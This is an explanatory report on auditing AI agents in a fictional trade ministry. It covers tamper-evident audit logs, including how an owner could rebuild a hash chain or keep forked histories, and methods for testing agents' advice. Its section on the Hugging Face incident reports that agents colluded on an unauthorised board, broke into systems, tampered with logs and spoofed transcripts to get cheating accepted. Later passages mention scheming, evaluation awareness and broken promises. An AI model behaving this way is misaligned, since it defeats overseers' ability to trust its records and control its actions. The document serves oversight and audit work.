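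Outside evaluators have usually depended on voluntary agreements, and Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer who dislikes the terms can withdraw. A ministry, as a paying customer, can write access into the contract before it signs, subject to any national-security exemptions. If the vendor later refuses access without adequate justification, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The contract should also require the vendor to preserve the exact version of the model that prepared the offer. Treaty disputes can begin years after the talks, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model several times.

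## Keeping a record that can be reconstructed and trusted

An inspector who has a preserved copy of the model can run new tests on it years after trade talks end. But the copy doesn't show which files the agent retrieved when it drafted a tariff offer or who approved the draft, and running the model again may produce a different offer. The inspector needs the audit log to establish those facts. This log is the stored record of the system's inputs, steps, tool calls, approvals and outputs. The ministry has to design it before the talks begin, because information the software doesn't record at the time can't be added to the log later.

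### Five conditions for a usable log

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the finding that an auditor hopes to write at the end. They represent it as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the verdict (comply or violate), r is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the log from alteration. The paper sets five conditions because each element needs its own kind of evidence.

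*Action recoverability* means that the log records actions relevant to the rules, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals, in enough detail to reconstruct them. An entry that gives the time of a customs query but omits the query and its result is not enough.

*Lifecycle coverage* concerns whether the log records all phases of a run, including failed attempts, retries and approvals. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from one that worked around a check.

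*Policy checkability* means that someone can determine mechanically, from the log alone, whether the run followed each rule. It covers structural rules, such as "an analyst approves the figures before the negotiator sees the draft". Nian and colleagues leave rules that depend on meaning, such as "the offer must not hint at our priorities", to future research.

*Responsibility attribution* requires a chain from whatever carried out an action back to the person who started it, for example from a forecasting tool through two agents to a tariff analyst. *Evidence integrity*, on which the other four conditions depend, means that a later reader could detect any change to the log.

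Nian and colleagues compared earlier tools and frameworks against these five conditions and found none that met them all. Their evidence for the gap in working software is less convincing. They used a scanner that found 617 security weaknesses in six well-known open-source agent projects, and they reason that software with basic security flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. But only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest-confidence tier. A later version of the scanner, run on the open-source assistant OpenClaw, automatically classed 615 of its 680 raw findings as likely false positives.

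*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a separate review drawing on 89 sources, supports the concern about responsibility. It found that few documented deployments reliably let people do all three of the following: trace each consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards.

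### Scoring the log of the tariff offer

Nian and colleagues give measures for each condition. The table applies the main measures to the invented trade ministry, using invented figures. The agent took 40 actions relevant to the ministry's rules, and each action has five required fields: the tool, its exact input, the result, the time and the requester.

| Measure | Calculation | Tariff offer |
|---|---|---|
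| Action coverage | Relevant actions with an entry ÷ all relevant actions | 36 ÷ 40 = 0.90 |
| Record fidelity | Required fields that survive ÷ required fields, averaged over the logged actions | 144 ÷ 180 = 0.80 |
| Phase coverage | Phases visible in the log ÷ all phases of the run | 7 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.88 |
| Gap burden | Number of steps in the missing phases | 4 |
| Rule decidability | Rules an auditor can decide from the log ÷ all rules | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 |
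| Attribution completeness | Relevant actions with a whole chain of responsibility ÷ all relevant actions | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |

Taken separately, the first two scores make the log look more complete than it is. The 40 actions have 200 required fields in total, and the log contains 144 of them, so the inspector has 72% of the detail she needs. The scores also don't show which parts are missing. Suppose the four unlogged actions all belong to one phase, in which the ministry's software rejected a first draft for exceeding the ceiling on lost revenue and the agent revised its import forecast until the draft passed. The log would show only an offer that respects the ceiling.

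She also needs a way to know that there were 40 actions, because she cannot count missing entries by reading the log. The customs database keeps its own list of queries, the forecasting tool may keep another, and the vendor's bill may give the number of model calls. If the database received nine queries from the agent and the log contains seven, two queries are missing from the log.

The decidability score is low because the log lacks one field. It records that someone approved the draft, but not who. Three of the ten rules depend on that person's identity: a tariff analyst has to check the figures, the lead negotiator has to accept the offer, and only the minister may change the mandate. The inspector therefore cannot tell whether these rules were followed. The paper marks this outcome ⊥, meaning undecidable from the record.

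This follows because an auditor can decide a rule only if every field it requires appears in at least one relevant entry. If a required field appears in none of them, the verdict is ⊥. Logging more events doesn't help if the new entries also omit the missing field, such as the approver.

Adding the field raises decidability to 1.0 if the software fills it in and the rules' other fields are present. This helps only with later runs. For the offer already sent, the inspector would have to look for a signed memo or an email. Anyone with access to the form can type a name in the field, so *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) recommends a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the particular action.

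Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when every required measure reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, but they offer no evidence on where to set the thresholds. An average of 0.90 could be acceptable for routine searches but useless if the missing tenth includes the approvals. A ministry would do better to list the few actions that must always appear, such as changes to the mandate and transfers of text outside the building, and treat any missing entry for them as a failure.

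### How a hash chain exposes changes

The paper grades integrity in four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries without leaving a trace. At level 1, the software lets people add entries but not delete or reorder them. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length that serves as its fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common choice, the fingerprint is 256 bits long. The same text always gives the same result, changing one digit of the text gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry carries the fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose the log has three entries:

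1. The agent opens the customs table dated 3 March. The recorder calculates h₁ = H(entry 1).
2. The agent forecasts imports. The recorder adds h₁ to this entry and calculates h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁).
3. An analyst approves the draft. The recorder adds h₂ and calculates h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂).

Suppose an official changes "3 March" to "24 March" to hide the use of an old table. When the inspector recalculates h₁, the result no longer matches the copy in entry 2. The official could replace that copy, but this would change h₂, which would then no longer match the copy in entry 3.

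An official who controls the whole log can alter an entry and, because the hash function is public, recalculate every fingerprint from that entry onward to produce a chain with no broken links. At the speed Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, rebuilding 10,000 entries would take about half a second. A hash chain therefore offers little protection against tampering by its owner unless someone else has kept one of the original fingerprints.

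The end of the chain is also exposed, because no later entry contains the last fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. For both kinds of change, the chain alone detected nine of the ten and missed the one at the final entry. The simulated attacker evidently did not rebuild the chain, or it would have detected far fewer changes.

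A signature makes the log harder to rewrite undetected. The recorder signs the latest fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the negotiating team holds the secret key, it can rewrite the log and sign the new version, so another office should hold that key. The inspector should get the public key from that office, because someone who rewrote the log could also replace a public key stored next to it.

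Depositing the latest fingerprint elsewhere gives stronger protection. Each evening the ministry could send that day's last fingerprint, such as h₃, to the national audit office. If someone later alters an entry from before the deposit, the rebuilt chain will produce a different fingerprint from the one on file. Comparing logs with the deposit also exposes a forked history, in which the owner keeps two internally consistent logs and shows a different one to each auditor. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, checking the chain alone detected none of the ten forks, while comparison with outside deposits detected all of them.

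The audit office would learn almost nothing about the talks from an entry's fingerprint, unless the entry was very short. For example, someone who knows that an entry contains only a tariff between 0% and 20% could calculate the fingerprint of every possible tariff and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places for the deposit. A timestamping service signs a statement that a fingerprint existed at a certain time. A transparency log is a list that outsiders can check and that its operator can only add to. A public blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain, so the parties don't have to agree on a trusted keeper. Bindschaedler and colleagues built their system around a blockchain, but they conclude that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audit, and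 that a timestamping service or transparency log may be better where the parties already agree on an auditor. A ministry with a national audit office already has such an auditor, but two states that jointly run a system to monitor a treaty might not.

None of these methods protects entries written after the last deposit, so longer intervals between deposits leave more entries exposed. They also can't detect actions that bypassed the recorder or entries that were false when written. Signing an old log doesn't solve these problems, because a signature can reveal only changes made after signing.

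### What the protection costs

Nian and colleagues tested their own program, Aegis, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against the operator's rules and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Aegis records every decision in a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It also blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the case.

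Their list of what the 8.3 milliseconds cover does not mention waiting for the entry to reach permanent storage. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines that wait. If a system releases an action before saving its record, a crash in between erases the evidence of the action. Beshane's recorder issues a signed receipt for each decision that specifies whether the record had reached storage. A ministry could hold back a draft until it has a receipt confirming that the record was stored.

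| Design | Median delay per action | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, as tested by Nian and colleagues | 8.3 ms | The log identifies the immediate actor but only part of the chain behind it. |
| Beshane, August 2026 | 0.14 ms without waiting for storage, 16.0 ms with it | Whoever holds the signing key can still keep two histories. |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues, September 2026 | 0.05 ms | Actions that bypass the recorder leave no entry. |

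These figures come from different machines and cover different work, so they don't show which design is fastest. Beshane's 16 milliseconds applies to four simultaneous streams of requests. With eight streams the delay doubled, because the recorder writes one entry at a time to keep them in order. The 0.05-millisecond figure excludes communication with the blockchain, which the designers expect to happen in the background. Beshane also admits that an earlier paper on the same system reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce, which is a good reason to ask any vendor for a repeatable test.

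Even the slowest median would add less than a second to the tariff agent's 40 actions. Outside deposits can be cheap, depending on where the ministry makes them. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that depositing fingerprints for 100,000 entries, in batches of 100, would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Staff time to define the fields, guard the keys and read the results is probably the larger expense, but none of the three papers measures it.

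None of these teams has tested its design in a ministry. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic workloads, plus 38 events from real runs of a coding agent. Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a single system under all five conditions.

### Recovering information when part of the log is missing

An agent's text often gets separated from its log. Someone copies a paragraph into a memo, another department pastes the memo into a briefing, and the record of which agent wrote what stays in the original software.

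Nian and colleagues tested a method called implicit execution tracing, which hides a signal in the text itself. The method slightly shifts the model's probabilities for each next word, using a different secret key for each agent. The shift is too small to notice in one sentence but adds up over a longer passage. An auditor with the keys slides a window along the finished text, calculates which agent's signal fits best at each point, and marks a boundary where the best fit changes.

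The researchers ran groups of four to six agents that passed work along a chain, through a central coordinator or down a branching tree. The method attributed 82% to 87% of the text fragments to the correct agent. The passages it marked out also overlapped well with the true ones, scoring 0.81 to 0.84 out of 1.

The method did much worse when the researchers removed all agent identifiers, scoring between 21.5% and 24.5% for agent-level attribution. The comparison methods scored at most 4.2%. With four to six agents, a random guess would be right 17% to 25% of the time. Since the comparison methods scored far below that, the measure is probably stricter than a simple match. Even so, an inspector could hardly blame a particular agent on this evidence.

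The ministry would also have to install the signals beforehand. The tests covered accidental damage to records, not deliberate attempts to erase the signal. Even a perfect result would identify only the agent that wrote a passage, not which customs table it had read or who approved the text. It therefore could not show whether any of the three approval rules had been followed.

### What investigators could learn from the Hugging Face records

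In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to work out what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

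The records allowed investigators to reconstruct much of what happened. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, although each ran in a separate, closed environment. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. In a thread archived by The Code, one of the investigators wrote that the team could map the overall story and understood fairly well, in aggregate, how the agents reasoned about helping one another and whether they knew their behaviour was undesired. Hugging Face's forensic staff had separately reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs.

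Individual records were less dependable. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to make the test's scoring program accept cheating. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so an auditor who relied on a single transcript could have been reading a fabrication. A ministry can guard against this by keeping the log where the agent has no permission to write and comparing it with records held elsewhere, as the inspector did with the customs database's list of queries.

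Three people had six days to review the messages, and each would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day, so they used AI models to help. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk as saying that this analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. A ministry that uses a language model to summarise its logs could have the same problem, because the summarising model also reads an agent's justification for using an old table.

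OpenAI also controlled what the team could investigate. The Indian Express reports that the company set the terms and limited the inquiry to one week, although the agents had been breaking into systems unnoticed for two months. Greenblatt gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI defined as in scope. The version of the report by Wijk and colleagues on Redwood's website gives 26 June to 13 July, which still leaves out much of the two months. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is useful assurance about the material they saw, but it does not cover the weeks outside their remit.

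Finding the cause would have required different records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full inquiry should establish, including whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months. A ministry's own log doesn't record how the vendor trained the model, so if an agent repeatedly ignores its mandate, the ministry may be able to prove that this happened but not explain why.

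The two months in which nobody noticed also expose a weakness in one of the log measures. Nian and colleagues define detection latency as

t_detect − t_violate

where t_violate is the time of the violation and t_detect is the earliest time at which someone *could* determine it from the log. A system can score well on this measure while nobody reads the log. Public disclosure may come much later still. An OpenAI agent's access to Australian Medicare files in June 2026, for example, became public only in September. Those two dates do not reveal how much of the delay came before anyone noticed and how much came between noticing and disclosure. An auditor should record both times separately, because better alerts would shorten the first delay, while the second depends on who has a duty to report and by when. The ministry can set a deadline for the second in its contract with the vendor.

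### What to keep, for how long and who may read it

Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things about each action: what the model proposed, which checks the software ran, who approved the action, what command was executed, what changed as a result, which sources and environment were involved, which software versions were running, and who had delegated the task. Recording the proposal separately from the command can reveal important errors. If the agent asked for the current customs table and a faulty tool opened last year's, a single entry for "customs query" would hide the mismatch.

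Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 entries, of which only one was relevant, while a query on the right field returned only that entry. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so real investigators may gain less.

The designs differ on whether to store the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it can contain private or proprietary material, and some vendors' contracts may forbid storing it. Google's guidance on secure agents favours recording intermediate reasoning where feasible. The Hugging Face case supports this, since the investigators relied on written reasoning to understand what the agents knew and intended. The reasoning may be untrue, but inspectors can test it only if the ministry has kept it.

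The ministry should also keep the documents the agent read, because a link to the customs table will no longer lead to the version the agent saw if the statistics office replaces the file. To save space, the ministry can store one copy of each document and put its fingerprint in every entry that refers to it. The inspector can then use the fingerprint to confirm that she has the right version.

The log is an attractive target for spies because it contains the mandate, the ceiling on lost revenue, the offers that the agent considered and dropped, and the negotiator's corrections. A foreign government that obtained it could work out how far the ministry was prepared to go, which the final memo might not reveal. The log should therefore carry at least the classification of its most sensitive entry, and perhaps a higher one if individually harmless entries reveal the negotiating position when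 read together. But a high classification limits who can check the log, and the tariff specialist who would spot an outdated table may not have the clearance.

Encryption can ease this conflict. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's content with its own key and store it separately from the fingerprints. An inspector who needs three entries out of a thousand receives three keys. To prove that those entries belong to the original log, the recorder combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one number represents the whole batch. To check one entry in a batch of 100, the inspector needs only about seven other fingerprints to recalculate that number and compare it with the deposited one. But the software derives the individual keys from a batch key, so anyone who obtains the batch key can read the entire batch.

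The ministry may need the log's full content if a dispute over the tariff agreement arises years after signature, but each extra year of storage gives an intruder more time to find it. The ministry could reasonably keep the content until the agreement's period for raising disputes has ended, and keep the fingerprints and the audit's findings for longer. To delete the content, it would destroy the individual encryption keys, along with the batch keys and the master key behind them, since either could be used to regenerate the individual keys. If the content is lost too early, the deposited fingerprint proves only that a log once existed, so a second encrypted copy at another site is worth the added risk.

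The ministry should also divide control of the log. The agent's software can add entries, the negotiating team can read its own entries but not change them, a security office can hold the keys, and the audit office can hold the fingerprints. The system should also record each time someone opens the log. The contract should require the vendor to protect any copies it holds of the prompts, files and drafts in the same way, and to delete them by the same date.

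## Testing the advice a system gives

Even a complete log covers only the negotiations that took place. The trade ministry's inspector may also want to know what the agent would have advised if the neighbouring country had been a rival, or if the minister had set a Friday deadline. She can find out by running invented cases through the agent and counting its answers. She needs to fix the scenarios, repeat each run, swap country names, reword the prompt and compare the answers with those of human experts. She must repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the model. Researchers have published few evaluations of real statecraft, so most of the evidence for these steps comes from military crises and board games. The methods are likely to apply to a ministry's work better than the numerical results do.

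### Fixing the scenarios

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed example to copy. The team, from the Futures Lab at CSIS and the company Scale AI, produced 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, two countries are discussing a trade agreement on cars that would lower prices, but unions in the first country fear that jobs will move to the second. The model has to recommend joining or rejecting the deal.

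Each scenario has two or three fixed answers and placeholders for the countries. Filling in real names turned the 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions. At least two people other than the author reviewed each scenario for language that might push a model towards one answer.

None of the questions has a correct answer, so the benchmark measures how often a model chooses each option. A few scenarios fit so many pairs of countries that they appear more than 1,500 times, while most appear fewer than 100 times. The researchers calculated a rate for each scenario and then averaged the rates, so that the common scenarios would not dominate the results.

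One study tested seven models from 2024. In escalation scenarios with three options, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models chose force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were more restrained. In cooperation scenarios, every model recommended the cooperative option more than 75% of the time to each of the five main countries, and the differences between models were not statistically significant. A ministry that chose a model for trade talks because it showed restraint in military crises would therefore be relying on the wrong test.

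The inspector could base her own scenarios on closed negotiations, changing the names and amounts. She should also write down what she will count before the first run. In the tariff case, a "hard line" might mean any reply that advises refusing every concession or threatening retaliation. If she chose the definition after reading the answers, she could unintentionally pick one that made the agent look good.

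### Repeating each run

Researchers in this field found fairly early that models give unstable advice on crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations and found that most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues summarised that work in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) and measured the instability in newer models. They ran each of 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy five times on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

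In the crisis scenarios, a model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asks once can't tell whether the answer is the usual one.

A model can also be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

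Two settings affect the results of repeated tests. One is the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled on every run. In the arms-control questions, which had two options, Llama chose whichever came second 65% of the time, so a fixed order would have distorted its results. The other is "temperature", which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. The 2025 benchmark set it to zero for the models the researchers could run themselves, so that each question produced the model's most probable answer. This makes results easy to reproduce but hides variation that users may encounter. The inspector should test at the temperature the ministry uses.

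### How many runs are enough

Suppose the inspector runs one tariff scenario 100 times with country X as the other side and 100 times with country Y. The agent advises a hard line in 30 runs for X and 18 for Y. The 95% interval for the gap is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of runs for each country. With these figures it comes to 12 ± 11.7 percentage points, or about 0 to 24. The agent may treat the two countries almost alike, or it may be far harsher towards X. With 400 runs each and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 6 to 18 points. Quadrupling the runs halves the width, because n is under a square root.

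This calculation describes one scenario. If the inspector wants to know how the agent treats the two countries in general, she needs many scenarios, and repeated runs of the same scenario tend to resemble one another. A standard correction is

effective number of runs = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the total number of runs, m is the number per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical). In the nuclear benchmark's crisis scenarios, a comparable measure of agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.78. The table uses ρ = 0.6, with the same rates of 30% and 18%.

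| Scenarios per country | Runs of each | Total runs per country | Effective number | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 29 | −10 to 34 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 32 | −9 to 33 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 118 | 1 to 23 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 6 to 18 points |

With 20 scenarios, running each one 20 times instead of five barely narrows the interval. Writing more scenarios helps far more, although it takes more of the experts' time. The table applies when each country has different scenarios. If the inspector uses the same scenarios for both countries and compares the answers pair by pair, she can usually get a narrower interval, because a scenario that tends to produce hard-line advice does so for both.

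She should also limit the number of comparisons or require stronger evidence for each one. Ten countries make 45 pairs, and even if the agent treated all ten alike, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Jensen and colleagues corrected for this in the nuclear study.

Rare failures need a different calculation. The rule of thumb that 300 clean runs put the failure rate below about 1% comes from the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs when the true rate is p:

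(1 − p)³⁰⁰

An agent that fails in 1% of runs (p = 1%) would still pass the test about 5% of the time. A ministry that used such an agent 1,000 times a year should expect ten failures a year. To lower the limit on the failure rate to 0.1%, the inspector would need about 3,000 clean runs. For a rule as important as the ban on cuts to protected products, ordinary software that blocks any offer containing such a cut would be a better safeguard than more testing.

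### Changing the country

In the 2025 benchmark's two-option escalation scenarios, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The choice of scenarios could explain part of this gap, since some suited only certain countries (a naval blockade requires a navy). Jensen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the scenarios that all five countries shared, and the results were mostly the same. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports the same pattern across eight models, with France also receiving more escalatory advice.

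In the nuclear study, by contrast, models on average recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, the lowest rate among the nine nuclear-armed states tested. The two studies used different models and questions, so this doesn't refute the earlier result. But an auditor can't assume that models are generally more aggressive on behalf of Western governments, or that a pattern found in military crises will appear in trade talks.

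Differences between countries in a system's answers may reflect the countries' actual policies rather than bias. Pakistan's doctrine threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. China's policy is not to use nuclear weapons first, and a quarter of the answers that researchers reviewed with China as the acting state mentioned this. Jensen and colleagues point out that calling a difference a bias requires a neutral reference point. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) is an attempt to supply one.

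An inspector can test how a country's name affects the agent's advice by giving the agent the same invented file on trade volumes, existing agreements and past breaches, and changing only the name. If the advice reliably differs, the difference comes from what the model associates with the name. Officials may consider some of those associations relevant, such as a country's breach of an earlier customs agreement. In that case, the agent should cite the breach so that someone can check it.

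Most of the country results in these benchmarks compare the states receiving the advice. A ministry always seeks advice for its own state, so it needs to vary the other country in the scenario instead. The 2025 study lists a closer look at particular pairs of countries as future work.

### Changing the wording, the deadline and the language

The simplest rewording test removes or adds a sentence that shouldn't alter the recommendation. In the nuclear benchmark, researchers added one sentence saying the situation threatened the state's survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Together, they raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 points for DeepSeek and by about four points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that, in a simulated dispute over Greenland, wording that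 primed the models for coercion increased escalation in all eight models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, while wording that stressed norms strongly reduced it.

Deadlines may matter even more. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

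GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. It reached all-out war twice, but both times a rule that simulated accidents had replaced its choice with a more extreme one.

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may account for part of the change. With only 21 games, the percentages are also very uncertain. The inspector can run a cleaner test by giving the agent the same tariff file with and without the line "the talks end on Friday". If the deadline makes the agent propose larger concessions, the lead negotiator should know this before the final week.

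Multilingual ministries should also vary the language of their tests. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the effect of language by giving nine models the same history of a conflict between two invented states and asking only for the last decision, so earlier choices couldn't affect the result. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to the summary by Jensen and colleagues. Even an accurate translation of a mandate could similarly produce different advice from the original.

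The ministry's own standing instructions can also have a large effect. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) studied language models in the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and then all move at once. The researchers rewrote the instructions to encourage attack, and the final version included lines such as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE". The share of orders in which the model Mistral-Small kept a unit in place fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine games out of ten with the aggressive instructions, up from three.

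### Comparing the answers with those of experts

If the agent advises a hard line in 30% of runs, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what trade officials would have done. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Neither the 2025 benchmark nor the nuclear one has a human comparison. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts can disagree sharply, so a useful baseline would need answers from a wide range of people.

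A ministry has an easier task because it only needs to know how its own negotiators would respond. The inspector could give ten officials the same scenarios as the agent before they see its answers. If they split six to four, an agent that gives both answers may be reflecting a real dilemma. If all ten refuse a concession that the agent recommends in half its runs, someone should read those runs closely. The officials may share a blind spot, so agreement with them doesn't establish that the advice is good, but the comparison does show where the agent would change what the ministry does.

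Experts can also mark free-text answers without knowing whether a person or the agent wrote them. The task card has two officials mark the answers separately because markers can disagree. In the nuclear study, two researchers compared 40 free-text proposals with the models' usual multiple-choice answers. Both found a match in 20 cases, and only one did in another 8.

### Checking whether a system keeps its promises

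An agent that drafts letters to another government can also make commitments on the ministry's behalf. If it offers faster customs checks on Monday but leaves them out of Thursday's draft, the other government may suspect bad faith. Testing each answer separately won't reveal this inconsistency, because it appears only when the two are compared.

Duffy and colleagues developed a way to measure how often a model breaks its promises in Diplomacy. The tested model always played France, and two copies of GPT-4o served as judges. The first judge picked out the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: defence, joint attack, neutrality and support for another player's units. If a message seemed to contain several promises, the researchers kept the one the judge was most confident about. The second judge compared the promise with the orders France submitted next. It counted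 a promise as broken if the orders violated it directly or indirectly, or if France failed to do what it had promised.

Over eight games per model, the share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. Models kept promises of neutrality most reliably, breaking 10% to 30% of them, and these promises often require a player only to leave someone alone. They broke 66% to 76% of their promises of support. Kimi K2 made more promises to join attacks, which all the models often broke. But if it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini and broken each type at the rate it actually did, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

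These numbers measure unreliability, which may or may not involve deception. In the main performance test, the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the researchers note that orders to support other units were frequently invalid. A model could therefore promise support, try to give it and fail because its order was invalid. The scoring would count that as a broken promise. The model's intention matters less to the country that relied on the promise, but it affects the remedy, since a ministry can fix badly formatted orders with better software.

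The judges are another source of error. In a check on 50 messages, they agreed 84% of the time, which sounds high. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.5:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Solving for chance agreement shows that the judges in this check would have agreed on about 68% of the messages by luck. They were all GPT-4o, run at different temperatures, so they could have made the same mistakes. People should label a sample of the messages before anyone relies on the rates.

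To adapt the method, the inspector would list every commitment in the agent's letters, with its conditions and date, and compare each one with all later drafts. The game version checks only the next set of orders, but a promise in trade talks may fall due months later or lapse because the other side did not meet a condition. She would also need separate categories for commitments the agent dropped by mistake, those an official withdrew, and those too vague to score.

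### Games, multiple choice and suspected tests

The board game Diplomacy has fixed rules and a winner, and Duffy and colleagues ended their games at a set year. A player who breaks a promise near the end risks little because no further rounds follow. Governments have to deal with one another again, so they would risk more by doing the same. No model in Payne's simulation ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. The same refusal would be a serious defect in a trade adviser, but the models may still concede in trade talks. Every game between them ended with a winner, while a tariff agreement can leave both countries better off. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. Such studies are better evidence that a deadline or an instruction *can* change a model's behaviour than of how often it will do so in a ministry.

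Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what diplomats do. In one scenario from the 2025 benchmark, a country facing a possible attack could start a war, threaten force or back down. One model's output recommended a fourth option, combining renewed diplomacy with defensive preparations, and ranked the threat as the least problematic of the three listed. The researchers recorded this as a recommendation to threaten force. When a model gave a similar answer about another pair of countries but chose none of the listed options, they recorded a refusal.

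The nuclear study tested how much a fixed list of options matters by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 19% of answers about crises and 39% of answers in the other areas. In arms control, they chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation. Negotiators spend much of their time on conditional offers, so the inspector should let the agent write a full memo and have people score it, even though this takes more work than tallying multiple-choice answers.

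A model may also behave differently when the situation looks like a test. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports that several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. The game results therefore do not predict how those models would respond to a plain request from an official.

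In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published more direct evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They studied whether OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models would secretly break rules in artificial situations designed to encourage it. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and experiments indicated that this awareness made secret rule-breaking less likely. The study covered two models and a specific kind of misconduct, and some of the results came after training meant to prevent it. It did not test foreign-policy advice, so the size of any such effect on a tariff agent is unknown.

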